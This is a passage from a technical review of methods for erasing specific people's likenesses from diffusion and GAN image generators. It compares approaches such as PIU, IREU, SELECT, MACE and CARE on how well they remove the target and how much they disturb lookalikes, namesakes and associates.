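EG3D generates little besides heads, but diffusion models can place a face in any scene. Researchers who edit diffusion models have borrowed from the work on names. In Arc2Face, a face embedding replaces a word in the prompt, so it works like a name that anyone can compute from a photograph.

PIU, the method of Cancino Estrada and colleagues, adapts ESD's training target to such embeddings:

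$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_f)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,c_a)-\eta\big[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,c_f)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,c_a)\big]$$

Here $c_f$ is the encoded embedding of the target person, and $c_a$ is the encoded embedding of the replacement, another person in the data. ESD uses the empty prompt where PIU uses $c_a$. In Arc2Face, an empty prompt still produces a generic face, and steering towards it made the pictures unrealistic. With $\eta=0$, the model would learn to draw the replacement instead of the target. The researchers found that this left recognisable traits of the target person, so their main test uses $\eta=1$, which pushes the prediction past the one for the replacement by a distance equal to the gap between the predictions for the two people.

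To cover the space between the target person's known embeddings, PIU mixes them in random proportions at each training step and trains on the mixtures. A separate loss, with ten times the weight, keeps the predictions for other people's embeddings unchanged.

Without that protection, the edit also made other people look like the replacement. In a smaller experiment that removed ten people one at a time, the retained people's similarity to their own photographs dropped to 0.23, while their similarity to the replacement was 0.40. With the protection, the figures were 0.71 and 0.02.

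Cancino Estrada and colleagues train only 4.29% of the model, in the cross-attention layers where the internal numbers differ most from one person to the next. Training all 900 million weights reduced the retained people's similarity to 0.29, even with the protective loss.

The main comparison used 50 people from CelebA-HQ, hand-picked to vary race and gender. Each was removed from a fresh copy of Arc2Face. The scores compare the generated faces with the average embedding of the corresponding person's photographs.

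| Method | Target person | Retained people |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited Arc2Face | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| SISS | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| UCE | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| WID | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| PIU | 0.31 | 0.72 |

SISS is meant to subtract the target person's contribution to training, and WID is an earlier method for removing faces from diffusion models. UCE left most of the likeness in place in Arc2Face. The team had to adapt all three older methods to Arc2Face, so the original versions might do better in the models they were designed for.

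PIU's score of 0.31 for the target person is a little above the 0.25 that is typical of a lookalike. The generated face is probably no longer the cousin's, but it may still remind people of her. AdaFace gave nearly the same results as ArcFace, with 0.31 for the target person and 0.71 for the retained people.

The researchers also report a combined score, which divides the share of retained pictures that a recogniser identifies correctly by the corresponding share for the target person plus 0.01. PIU scores 88.96 and WID 49.28. This score exaggerates small differences. If the recogniser identified every retained picture and none of the target person's, the score would be 100, but identifying one target picture in 25 would lower it to 20.

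PIU needs more data on the target person than GUIDE does. The people in the test had an average of 15 photographs each, and PIU trained on about two thirds of those photographs. It also needs embeddings of many other people for its protective loss. The team removed only one person at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether five people could be removed from the same model.

### Editing the part that reads the photograph

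In the portrait apps that worry Shi and colleagues, a CLIP image encoder converts the uploaded photograph into a list of numbers for the diffusion model. IREU edits only that encoder, so that it converts photographs of the target person into numbers that represent a different face.

Shi and colleagues' simplest version pushed the target person's whole encoding away from its original value. This removed her but also damaged other people's portraits, presumably because most of the encoding describes features such as hair, lighting and pose. The researchers therefore looked for the numbers in the encoding that represent identity.

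They do this with a face swap. A program puts a stranger's face into the cousin's photograph and leaves the rest of the picture as it was. If $z$ is the encoding of the original and $z_f$ that of the swapped version, the difference $\Delta z=z-z_f$ should mostly reflect identity. IREU keeps the 40% of positions where the difference is largest, marks them in a mask $M$, and sets a new goal for the encoder:

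$$\tilde z=z+\alpha\,(M\odot\Delta z),\qquad \alpha=100$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that the mask switches off all the other positions. Since $\Delta z$ points from the stranger to the cousin, adding a hundred times that difference moves the encoding away from the stranger and far past the cousin. The developer doesn't choose who replaces her, and the replacement is whoever the diffusion model draws from that distant point.

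The mask depends somewhat on which stranger the program uses. With ten different strangers, any two masks shared about 70% of their positions, compared with the 40% expected by chance. So a fairly stable set of positions responds to identity, but the set has no sharp boundary.

Shi and colleagues tested IREU on CelebA-HQ with one photograph per target person, removing either one person or five. They compared generated portraits of the target people with real photographs of them, including photographs that the edit hadn't used. For retained people, the last two columns compare portraits made with the same prompt before and after the edit. BIA is an earlier method that edits the diffusion network.

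| Method | Unseen photographs of target, 1 removed | Unseen photographs of target, 5 removed | Retained people, 1 removed | Retained people, 5 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIA | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Whole encoding pushed away | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| IREU | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Pushing the whole encoding away almost destroyed the likenesses of the people meant to be kept when five others were removed. IREU's score fell by 0.07 as the number of people removed rose from one to five, a modest loss but a noticeable one for so few removals. The researchers also asked 54 people whether portraits from before and after the edit showed the same target person. With five people removed, participants said yes for 12.5% of IREU's pairs and 59% of BIA's.

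An edited encoder can be moved to another app, so one edit could serve several products. Shi and colleagues put theirs into PhotoMaker, a different portrait generator that uses the same kind of encoder, without any further training. The target people scored 0.14 against their earlier portraits, and the retained people scored 0.84. But as with TEA's text encoder, a user running the generator at home can undo the edit by putting the original encoder back.

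### Removing a picture that nobody can ask for

Some diffusion models take neither a name nor a photograph. They generate a face from random noise, so there is no input to block or redirect. In *Unlearning the Unpromptable*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) remove particular pictures from such a model.

They take the unwanted photograph $x^f$ and make an edited copy $x^s$ that shows a different face in the same setting, which takes less than five seconds. Then they add noise to the unwanted photograph as in ordinary training, but give the model a false answer about what the noise was:

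$$\epsilon'=\frac{x^f_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x^s}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Here $x^f_t$ is the noisy photograph and $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the original is left in it. If the model subtracts $\epsilon'$, it recovers the edited copy instead of the real photograph. At the same time the model continues its normal training on other faces. When the two kinds of training pull the weights in opposite directions, the program drops the part of the removal update that would harm the other faces. If $g_f$ is the removal update and $g_r$ the ordinary one, it uses

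$$g_f'=g_f-\frac{g_f\cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r\qquad\text{whenever } g_f\cdot g_r<0$$

Lee and colleagues argue that such a replacement can disturb a model less than retraining without the photograph would. They prove this for ridge regression, a simple way of fitting a line to data. If the point's input $x$ stays the same and only its value changes from $y$ to $y'$, then replacing it moves the line less than deleting it whenever

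$$|y'-y|<\frac{|x^\top\theta^*-y|}{|1-x^\top A^{-1}x|}$$

where $\theta^*$ describes the original line and $A$ summarises the inputs. The right-hand side is the error that the line would make at that point if it had never been fitted to it. Replacement therefore wins if the new value is close to the old one, or if the point is so unusual that the line couldn't have predicted it. A photograph that a model has memorised might resemble such a point, but a diffusion model is a long way from a straight line.

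The team removed single CelebA-HQ portraits and, in a separate test, four celebrities one after another, using one picture of each: Robin Li, Kate del Castillo, Elva Hsiao and Ed Harris. To test a removal, they added noise to the portrait, had the original and edited models clean it up, and compared the two results with a program that detects copied images. They counted a portrait as forgotten if the score was below 0.4. The method scored 0.19 for one portrait and 0.21 for four. Given the same starting noise, the edited model still drew other faces much as before, with a structural similarity of 0.87 after one removal and 0.88 after four, where 1 means identical.

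Passing a copy-detection test doesn't show that the person has been removed. The researchers tried a mirror image of the portrait in place of an edited copy and counted its score of 0.40 as a pass, although the mirrored portrait still clearly shows Ed Harris. They also didn't test other photographs of the four celebrities. Their method is better suited to someone like Ann Graham Lotz, whose problem was one memorised portrait, than to Newton's cousin, who needs protection that covers future photographs.

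## Who should appear in the removed person's place?

A user who types Thandiwe Newton's name into an edited generator will still expect a picture, so the developer has to decide what it should show. One option is nobody in particular, specified by an empty prompt or a general term such as "a person", "a woman" or "a celebrity". The other is a specific face, which might be an average face, a synthetic one or that of another real person. The choice affects how completely the target person disappears and how much the edit changes images of other people.

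### Nobody in particular

An empty prompt gives the model little guidance on what to draw, though it seems the most neutral replacement. In *SELECT*, Tong Zhang and colleagues used SPEED to remove nine things, including cats, bananas and Spider-Man. When the replacement was an empty prompt, CLIP still recognised the removed thing in 46% of the pictures. With a specific replacement, such as a dog for a cat, the figure was 0.5%. The two versions also protected different lists of related things, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

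Removing a person without choosing a replacement can make generated faces less realistic. Of the four methods that Cancino Estrada and colleagues compared on Arc2Face, only SISS had no replacement. After SISS, faces looked visibly less realistic, and their average score on a face-quality measure fell from 0.76 to about 0.65 for both removed and retained people. Scores for the other three methods stayed at 0.75 or 0.76.

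A general term at least refers to a human being. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) uses "person" for every celebrity, while Sun and colleagues use "celebrity", which is closer in meaning to a famous name.

Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, create pairs of training pictures by replacing the person's name in the prompt with "a woman" or "a man". They edit generators that need only two to eight denoising steps instead of the usual 50 to 100. To remove Angelina Jolie, they first have the original model draw her from 64 prompts, such as "Candid photo of Angelina Jolie laughing outdoors". They then add noise to each picture and have the model remove it using the same prompt, with "a woman" in place of her name. Each pair has one picture of Jolie and one of somebody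 else, with much the same layout. Because the replacement is a different picture each time, no single face has to stand in for her.

Training teaches the model to prefer the second picture even when the prompt names Jolie. For each picture $x$, it compares the model's guesses at the finished image from two neighbouring noise levels, $t$ and $s$:

$$\Delta(x)=\|f_\theta(x_t,c)-f_\theta(x_s,c)\|^2-\|f_{\theta_0}(x_t,c)-f_{\theta_0}(x_s,c)\|^2$$

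Here $f_\theta$ is the guess of the model in training, $f_{\theta_0}$ is that of the original model, and $c$ is the prompt with Jolie's name. If $x^-$ is the picture of Jolie and $x^+$ the picture of the other woman, the training loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,[\Delta(x^+)-\Delta(x^-)]\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the edited model closer to the original. The loss falls as the guesses become steadier for the other woman and less steady for Jolie. A separate term helps preserve what the model draws for the prompts without a name.

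On DreamShaper V8, a few-step generator, the GIPHY detector recognised Jolie in 61% of pictures before the edit and in none afterwards. Recognition of four other celebrities fell from 68% to 55%. The edit worked less well on an older version of DreamShaper, where Jolie still appeared in 19% of pictures and recognition of the others fell from 69% to 50%.

Patel and colleagues also trained four earlier methods on the same pairs. On DreamShaper V8, all four removed Jolie completely, but the detector recognised the other celebrities in only 8% to 33% of the pictures meant to show them. So a sensible replacement doesn't prevent damage if the training method is unsuitable.

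### Near or far

Replacing the target with something similar should disturb less of the model, because the change is smaller. Zhang and colleagues tested this with ten targets, including cats, Mickey Mouse and the Eiffel Tower, varying how similar the replacement was. Unrelated replacements, such as "chair" for cats, lowered the model's score for the target by 25%, but also lowered the scores of closely related concepts by 4.5%. Replacements of the same general kind, such as "wolf", lowered the target's score by 16% and the related concepts' scores by 2.3%. Near-synonyms, such as "kitten", lowered the related concepts' scores by only 1.4%, but they barely removed the target.

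None of those targets was a real person. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), which also tested objects, found that removing a concept mostly damages related concepts. Removing one concept can harm a second more than removing the second harms the first.

For faces, the argument for distance is that a close replacement gives the training too little to work with. Cancino Estrada and colleagues express this with an approximation for the difference between the model's noise predictions for the target person, $c_f$, and the replacement, $c_a$:

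$$\epsilon(z_t,t,c_f)-\epsilon(z_t,t,c_a)\approx J\,(c_f-c_a)$$

The matrix $J$ describes how quickly the prediction changes as the encoded face changes. If the two faces are nearly the same, the right side is close to zero, and so is the change that training tries to make. The researchers also worry about very distant replacements, because the path to one may cross parts of the face space where the model doesn't draw realistic faces.

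Their method, PIU, therefore picks a random person whose embedding has a similarity of about 0.2 to the target person's. In a test with 20 people, the faces drawn after the edit had a similarity to the target person of 0.29 with replacements at 0.1, 0.39 at 0.2, and 0.46 at 0.3. The researchers say more distant replacements also do more harm to retained people, but those people's similarity to their own photographs stayed between 0.71 and 0.72 at all three levels. A separate measure of image quality for retained people was best at 0.2 and about equally poor at 0.1 and 0.3.

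The drawback of a more distant replacement is easier to see in a GAN, where a developer can move the replacement along a line through the average face. Chen and colleagues did this for one person from CelebA-HQ. The table shows how similar other photographs of that person remained to their earlier versions and how much the generator's faces changed overall, and lower is better for both.

| Position of the replacement | Similarity, other photographs of the target person | FID between original and edited generator |
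|---|---|---|
| 30 units before the average face | 0.59 | 5.09 |
| The average face | 0.35 | 5.92 |
| 10 units past it | 0.31 | 6.38 |
| 30 units past it | 0.26 | 7.04 |
| 60 units past it | 0.21 | 8.25 |

The average face is a borderline choice here because its score of 0.35 is above the roughly 0.25 typical of a lookalike. Moving further away removes the person more thoroughly but also changes the generator more. The test covered only one person, so the best distance could differ for others.

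### Choosing another celebrity

SELECT chooses a different replacement for each celebrity. It first prompts a language model, DeepSeek, for other celebrities in the same line of work, preferably of the same gender. The instructions rule out relatives, frequent collaborators, people easily confused with the target and anyone else on the removal list.

A second language model, BERT, then checks how strongly each candidate $a$ evokes the words most associated with the target person $c$. If $S(a)$ is the average probability that BERT gives those words in sentences about $a$, the measure is

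$$U(a,c)=\frac{S(a)}{S(c)}$$

The method keeps the candidates with the lowest values, because they share the fewest associations with the target person. From those, it picks the one whose name fits most naturally into prompts written for the target:

$$\mathrm{CoS}(a,c)=\frac1n\sum_{p}\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(p)}{\mathrm{PPL}(p^{a})}$$

PPL, or perplexity, measures how improbable a text is under a language model. The prompt $p^a$ is $p$ with the target's name replaced by the candidate's, and $n$ is the number of prompts. The procedure doesn't examine faces, so it relies on DeepSeek to avoid lookalikes.

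Zhang and colleagues tried the chosen celebrities with SPEED and MACE, and compared them with "a person".

| Method and replacement | $Acc_e$ | $Acc_s$ | $H_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEED, "a person" | 24.2% | 89.3% | 81.99% |
| SPEED, chosen celebrity | 12.7% | 88.7% | 87.99% |
| MACE, "a person" | 2.5% | 79.0% | 87.30% |
| MACE, chosen celebrity | 1.6% | 76.9% | 86.33% |

With SPEED, choosing a celebrity as the replacement almost halved how often removed people appeared, with little damage to how others were shown. With MACE, which already removed nearly everyone, the extra damage to retained people outweighed the gain. The improvement with SPEED may partly reflect its settings. The SPEED paper reports an $Acc_e$ of 5.9% for 100 celebrities, though with a lower $Acc_s$.

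Zhang and colleagues also report that celebrities are much less sensitive to the choice of replacement than objects or art styles. Averaged over seven kinds of replacement, 7% of the original score remained for celebrities and 81% for objects. But their figures imply scores before editing of about 0.95 for celebrities and 0.29 for objects, which suggests that they used a face recogniser for celebrities and CLIP similarity for objects. CLIP similarity is rarely near zero, even for unrelated pictures, so the comparison may be weak evidence about people.

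The actor Lupita Nyong'o appears 15 times on the list of chosen replacements, so prompts for 15 different people would all lead towards her face. Keanu Reeves, Natalie Portman and several others are both replacements and members of the retained group, whose pictures the edit is supposed to leave alone. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing each replacement separately can create conflicts when the list is long, and suggest assigning all the replacements together.

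### When the replacement is a near neighbour

In *The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One*, Zeynel Tok tested close replacements on Arc2Face. Tok first tried to reproduce PIU from its published settings, since no official code was available at the time, but couldn't find a usable balance between removing one person and keeping the others. Tok accepts that the reproduction may be faulty or the original description may lack details, so the failure is weak evidence against PIU. Cancino Estrada and colleagues have since published the official code.

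Tok instead placed a small adapter in front of the generator, which changes a face embedding $x$ before Arc2Face receives it:

$$A(x)=\frac{x+UDx}{\|x+UDx\|}$$

The matrix $D$ reduces the embedding's 512 numbers to eight, and $U$ expands them back to 512. Together they contain 8,192 weights. Training moves the target person's embeddings towards the replacement's average embedding and penalizes moving the embeddings of six retained people or a large background group. Every face passes through the adapter, which has no switch to turn it off for anyone but the target.

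Tok deliberately tested people who are easy to confuse. From the 5,956 people in CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs, Tok selected the 30 whose three nearest neighbours were closest to them. Each of the 30 removals involved the target person, those three neighbours and three people chosen at random. Tok tried four rules for choosing the replacement from the three neighbours: the nearest, the middle one, the least similar or a random one. For each removal and rule, Tok generated 168 pictures, using three photographs of each of the seven people and eight random starting points per photograph.

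A picture counted as showing a person if ArcFace placed it closer to that person than to the other six and the score passed a threshold with a false match rate of 1%.

| Replacement | Average similarity to target | Complete removals | Target still recognised | Retained people recognised | Replacement recognised in own pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 0.87 | 9 of 30 | 51.9% | 88.8% | 53.9% |
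| Random neighbour | 0.55 | 20 of 30 | 25.8% | 88.9% | 77.1% |
| Middle | 0.34 | 28 of 30 | 2.6% | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| Least similar | 0.29 | 30 of 30 | 0% | 88.9% | 94.3% |

Replacing the target person with the most distant of the three neighbours clearly removed them best, and it did no additional damage to the retained group as a whole. AdaFace, the second recogniser, still detected the target person in 49.5% of the same pictures when the nearest neighbour was the replacement, and in none when the most distant one was. For a given removal, the two recognisers' detection rates differed by 4.6 percentage points on average.

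Retention was about 98% for random people and 80% for near neighbours, and neither figure changed much from rule to rule. The nearest neighbour probably scored about 54% whoever the replacement was, because ArcFace confuses that person with the target. The average of 53.9%, 92.2% and 94.3% in the last column of the table is 80.1%, almost exactly the score for the three neighbours together under every rule. Tok instead concludes from that column that a nearest neighbour's own pictures are damaged most when that person serves as the replacement.

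Some of the nearest neighbours may be the target person under a second label. An average similarity of 0.87 is extremely high for two different people, since photographs of the same person in CelebA-HQ typically score around 0.8. Cancino Estrada and colleagues had this problem when they grouped celebrity photographs by similarity. With replacements at 0.4 or 0.5, the replacement could turn out to be the person they were trying to remove. If that happened here, the poor result for the nearest neighbour is partly due to labelling errors. The result would still be a useful warning for developers who let a program pick the closest match.

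Tok's and PIU's findings largely agree, although Tok presents the result as a challenge to earlier methods that choose replacements by proximity and names PIU as an example. PIU's preferred similarity of 0.2 is lower than the 0.29 average for even the least similar neighbours in this test.

The experiment has several limits, most of which Tok states. It used the hardest cases, so it can't show how often a near neighbour would fail for an ordinary person. It removed one person at a time, considered only three replacements for each, and covered only a generator built on ArcFace. Tok measured identity and face quality, but not whether pose, expression or apparent ethnicity stayed the same. The adapter leaves Arc2Face's weights unchanged, so anyone with a copy of the generator could run it without the adapter.

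### Passing the problem to someone else

Several methods avoid replacing the target person with a particular real person. Nguyen and colleagues use invented substitutes, and Shi and colleagues let the diffusion model determine the new face. A synthetic face could still resemble a real person by accident. A developer could check for this by comparing the new pictures with a large collection of faces, as Tok did with 5,964 people.

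Under the rule that removed the target person most reliably in that comparison, ArcFace matched every picture with a detectable face to the chosen replacement. A user who uploaded the target person's photograph to make a humiliating picture would therefore get one showing another real person, who may never have heard of the removal request. Tok used real replacements only because the test required them, and warns that doing so in practice may transfer the privacy or misuse risk to the replacement. Tok recommends using a synthetic face that identifies nobody, or the face of someone who has explicitly agreed.

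## What happens to lookalikes, namesakes and associates?

Removing Thandiwe Newton from a generator can change how it shows other people. Images of another person called Newton may change because prompts for that person include her surname. Images of a co-star may change because the model learned about both of them from the same film stills and captions. Images of a stranger who looks like her may change because a generator that accepts photographs represents their faces similarly. Researchers usually test all these people as one group of "similar" or "adjacent" identities, but because the causes differ, a remedy that helps the co-star may not help the stranger.

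### Shared names

A short calculation shows how an edit to one name spreads to another. Let $n$ be Newton's encoded name and $m$ somebody else's, both scaled to length 1. Suppose a developer wants the matrix $W$ in a cross-attention layer to produce an output for Newton's name that differs from the old one by $u$. The simplest edit that does this changes the matrix in one direction only:

$$W'=W+u\,n^\top$$

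Since $n^\top n=1$, the new output for Newton is $Wn+u$, as intended. For the other name, the new output is

$$W'm=Wm+(n\cdot m)\,u$$

The number $n\cdot m$ is the cosine of the angle between the two names' vectors. If it is 0.6, the other person's output moves by $0.6u$, which is 60% of the change meant for Newton. They don't necessarily lose 60% of their likeness, because a small shift may have no effect on what the generator produces while a slightly larger one changes it abruptly. But nothing in the edit specifies that the second person should stay the same.

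The same overlap is useful when both names belong to the target person. For example, an edit to "Thandiwe Newton" carries over almost completely to the older spelling, "Thandie". But it is a serious problem for people who share a full name. The names of the American actor Steve McQueen and the British film director Steve McQueen have a cosine similarity of 1, so only the surrounding words in a prompt could separate the two men. A filter that blocks the name has the same problem.

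The developer can protect the second person by taking their name out of the direction of the edit. With a cosine of 0.6, the new edit is

$$W'=W+\frac{u\,(n-0.6\,m)^\top}{0.64}$$

Newton's output still moves by $u$, and the other person's output doesn't move at all. However, the matrix has to change by 25% more to achieve this, which can increase the effect on a neighbour who isn't on the protected list. Suppose a third name has a cosine of 0.3 to Newton's and 0 to the protected one. The original edit would have passed on 30% of the change to this person, and the new one passes on 47%.

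Two people's names can overlap inside a model even if they don't share a surname. Shivam and colleagues compared the names of 100 celebrities inside Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder. The closest to Barack Obama was Michelle Obama, with an overlap of 0.574, followed by Joe Biden at 0.394, the actor Kerry Washington at 0.338 and the former British prime minister David Cameron at 0.332. The surname may not fully explain Michelle Obama's score, since she is also married to him and appears with him in thousands of photographs. These figures come from an intermediate layer of the encoder, so they don't give the exact share of an edit that would reach each person later in the model.

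### Bill Clinton and Bill Murray

Lu and colleagues used MACE to remove 100 celebrities, including Bill Clinton, from Stable Diffusion while trying to keep others, including Bill Murray. They single out Murray as a difficult case because he shares a first name with Clinton. In their sample pictures, several older methods damage his likeness, while MACE removes Clinton and leaves Murray recognisable.

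As with Paul Walker and Paul Wesley, an edit that alters the early denoising steps can disturb everyone who shares the first name. MACE therefore picks the noise levels for training from a distribution that mostly leaves those steps out:

$$\xi(t)=\frac1Z\Big(\sigma\big(0.05\,(t-200)\big)-\sigma\big(0.05\,(t-400)\big)\Big)$$

Here $t$ is the noise level out of 1,000, $\sigma$ is a smooth step from 0 to 1, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training uses a noise level of 300 about 150 times as often as 500.

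This choice accounted for much of MACE's success with 100 people. But $Acc_s$ averages over everyone on the list of people to keep, most of whom don't have Murray's problem, so it doesn't measure how much of the gain went to people with shared names. Lu and colleagues say the improvement is small when the list is short or when the names have no words in common.

Murray was also one of the 100 people whose names MACE explicitly protected during the edit, a protection most namesakes wouldn't have. The pictures show that MACE can separate two people named Bill when a developer has named both. Preserving a Bill who wasn't on the list would be a harder test.

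### Shared work and company

Wei and colleagues made the largest comparison of people similar to the target with people chosen at random. For each of the 50 celebrities in EMMA, they asked ChatGPT for the five most similar celebrities and picked another 15 at random. After removing the target, they generated 30 pictures of each of these people. The table shows how often the GIPHY detector recognised them.

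| Model | Random celebrities | Similar celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 78.7% | 82.2% |
| After ESD | 78.1% | 68.6% |
| After UCE | 86.6% | 81.4% |
| After MACE | 89.9% | 89.5% |
| After CA | 89.6% | 87.2% |

Some of the edited models beat the original, probably because each method's code generates pictures differently. The safest comparison is therefore between the two columns for the same model.

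In the unedited model, the similar celebrities were 3.5 points easier to recognise than the random ones. After ESD they were 9.5 points harder to recognise, a shift of 13 points. The shift was 8.7 points for UCE, 5.9 for CA and 3.9 for MACE. All four edits therefore made people similar to the target harder to recognise relative to random celebrities, although the difference for MACE is small and its score for similar people is still higher than the original model's.

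It is less clear what these people had in common with the target. ChatGPT chose them from names, and its instructions allowed both visual and other kinds of similarity. One target's list could be people with the same build and hair, and another's could be people who sing the same kind of music. A 13-point drop could come mostly from shared professions rather than similar faces, and the average can't separate the two.

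Tests with objects and artists show a similar pattern. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) tested five removal methods on EraseBench, a benchmark of related concepts. After the edits, CLIP's recognition of similar objects fell from 85.0% to between 64.3% and 82.7%, depending on the method. For artists with a related style, it fell from 69.0% to between 22.8% and 61.0%. For things that people usually mention together, such as the sun and the moon, removing one lowered recognition of the other from 88.5% to between 57.5% and 86.1%.

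The pairs are the closest parallel to a couple or a comedy duo, but these figures don't measure any real person's face. The researchers also used an empty prompt whenever a method needed a replacement, which may have made some of the edits cruder than necessary.

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested six erasure methods on 79 kinds of object, with variations such as "small red car". With CLIP as the judge, recognition of the things meant to be kept fell from about 92% to between 53% and 67%. The things whose descriptions were closest to the target's in the text encoder did worst, which is consistent with the calculation for names. But the researchers deliberately left people out of the test, and the result may not carry over to them, because a red bus has much more in common with a red car than Biden has with Obama.

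### Removing only what a prompt contains

The developer can vary the edit from prompt to prompt. Counterfactual Feature Steering, the method that Shivam and colleagues propose, measures how much of the target person each token contains and removes only that amount. It changes the text encoder's activations as the encoder processes the prompt and leaves the generator's weights alone.

Those numbers are hard to edit directly because each one contributes to many meanings. The method first passes them through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites them as a much longer list $z_t$ in which most entries are zero. Ideally, each entry stands for something narrower, such as a particular person or a style of photograph. Training the autoencoder on 4,000 prompts about 100 celebrities took about two hours, and the researchers used the same one for every removal.

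To remove Obama, they compare the average list for prompts that name him, $\mu^f_t$, with the average for all the others, $\mu^r_t$. They keep the 48 features that best distinguish the two groups. The difference between the averages on those features, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $\hat d_t$ for each position $t$ in the prompt. When a user types a new prompt, the method measures how far each token lies along that direction and takes some or all of that distance away:

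$$\alpha_t=\max\big((z_t-\mu^r_t)\cdot\hat d_t,\;0\big),\qquad z_t'=z_t-s\,\alpha_t\,\hat d_t$$

With $s=0$ nothing changes, and with $s=1$ the token ends up no more like Obama, in this one direction, than the average of the other prompts. A token already below that average doesn't change. Stronger steering therefore can't keep pushing a prompt towards nonsense, as some earlier methods did by subtracting a fixed amount.

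The formula may still change how the model shows Biden. He is one of 99 people in the average, and if his tokens lie further in Obama's direction than most, because both men were presidents, the formula removes the excess. The researchers make the same point about Cristiano Ronaldo and Lionel Messi, whose directions overlap more than most.

The method also reacts to descriptions. "CEO of Tesla" produced a signal 63% as strong as Elon Musk's name did, and "Founded SpaceX" produced one 55% as strong. This helps remove Musk, but it means the direction contains his job as well as his face. A prompt that describes a colleague by the same company could trigger the method too.

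Shivam and colleagues tested eight targets: Obama, Biden, Musk, Bill Gates, Messi, Ronaldo, Bradley Cooper and Scarlett Johansson. Each had four adjacent people, mostly from the same line of work. Obama's were Biden, Donald Trump, Narendra Modi and Abraham Lincoln, and Johansson's were Anne Hathaway, Emma Stone, Natalie Portman and Mila Kunis. The average ArcFace similarity between faces from before and after the edit was 0.160 for the targets and 0.760 for the adjacent people.

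The gap is wide, but the evidence for it is thin. ArcFace found no face in 20.8% of the target pictures and 3.4% of the adjacent ones. The averages cover only 38 target faces and 56 adjacent ones, which implies totals of about 48 and 58 pictures. The comparison faces also came from the unedited generator, not from photographs. For some people, the unedited generator's pictures from different prompts had a similarity of only about 0.15 to each other. For such a person, a score of 0.160 after the edit is weak evidence that the edit removed them, because the model was hardly drawing one consistent person before.

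The researchers also didn't include Michelle Obama among the four adjacent people they checked after removing Barack Obama, though her name was by far the closest to his in their measurements. They acknowledge that no standard benchmark exists for this kind of test and that their choice of people was a best effort.

A separate comparison provides some evidence that the sparse features help. When the researchers applied the same kind of correction directly to the encoder's numbers, without the autoencoder, removal was slightly stronger but adjacent people's faces changed more. Their similarity to their earlier faces was 0.722, compared with 0.848 with the autoencoder. Like TEA, the method suits a company that runs the generator on its own servers.

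### Leaving out what other people share

Images of Biden might also be better preserved if the developer removed only what is peculiar to Obama. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, July 2026) describes CARE, a method that attempts this with a handful of other people's names. It builds on AdaVD, a 2025 method that removes part of the values $v$ in cross-attention when they point in the same direction as the target's value $t$. Upman and colleagues argue that $t$ also contains things every celebrity portrait needs, such as the general structure of a face.

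CARE records the values for about six other concepts, known as anchors, and stacks them as the rows of a matrix $B$. If $M$ is the number of anchors, the new direction is

$$d=\Big(\tfrac1M B^\top B+\gamma I\Big)^{-1}t$$

Multiplying by this inverse shrinks the parts of $t$ that the anchors share. Suppose $t$ has one unit of "face in general", where the anchors have an average squared strength of 1, and one unit of something found only in the target, where they have none. With $\gamma=0.2$, the shared part becomes $1/1.2$, or 0.83, and the distinctive part becomes $1/0.2$, or 5. The distinctive part now counts six times as much. CARE then subtracts whatever a prompt's value has in this direction:

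$$v'=v-\delta\,\frac{d\cdot v}{d\cdot d}\,d$$

The factor $\delta$ is close to zero unless the value resembles the target's, so most prompts should pass through nearly untouched.

The next table shows how much other celebrities' pictures changed when the researchers removed Bruce Lee or Melania Trump from the model. The figures are FIDs between pictures generated before and after the edit, so lower is better.

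| Person removed | Person kept | MACE | AdaVD | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruce Lee | Marilyn Monroe | 74.80 | 6.68 | 3.29 |
| Bruce Lee | Melania Trump | 68.83 | 5.08 | 4.37 |
| Bruce Lee | Anne Hathaway | 75.05 | 6.39 | 5.07 |
| Bruce Lee | Tom Cruise | 71.20 | 13.11 | 5.89 |
| Melania Trump | Bruce Lee | 78.07 | 7.32 | 6.33 |
| Melania Trump | Marilyn Monroe | 71.34 | 6.86 | 4.06 |
| Melania Trump | Anne Hathaway | 73.49 | 6.52 | 6.85 |
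| Melania Trump | Tom Cruise | 71.09 | 5.74 | 4.38 |

CARE changed the other pictures less than AdaVD did in seven of the eight rows, including all four for the removal of Marilyn Monroe. The exception is Anne Hathaway after the removal of Melania Trump, whom Upman and colleagues describe as more entangled with the people to be kept.

FID measures any change to a picture, including a new pose or background, so a score as high as MACE's 70 doesn't mean that a likeness is gone. The GIPHY detector still recognises most retained people after MACE. CARE's low scores don't prove that the faces are right, either. Bruce Lee and Tom Cruise also don't look alike, so comparing them doesn't show what happens to lookalikes.

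Two smaller experiments are more informative about close neighbours. Upman and colleagues present $\gamma$ as a gradual control over the trade-off between removal and preservation, but for Bruce Lee almost all of the removal happened between $\gamma=0.10$ and $\gamma=0.20$. At 0.10 the CLIP score for his pictures was 30.0, barely below the original model's, so the model could still depict him. At 0.20 the score was 17.2. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.20 to 1.00 hardly changed his score but kept increasing the damage to Tom Cruise's pictures.

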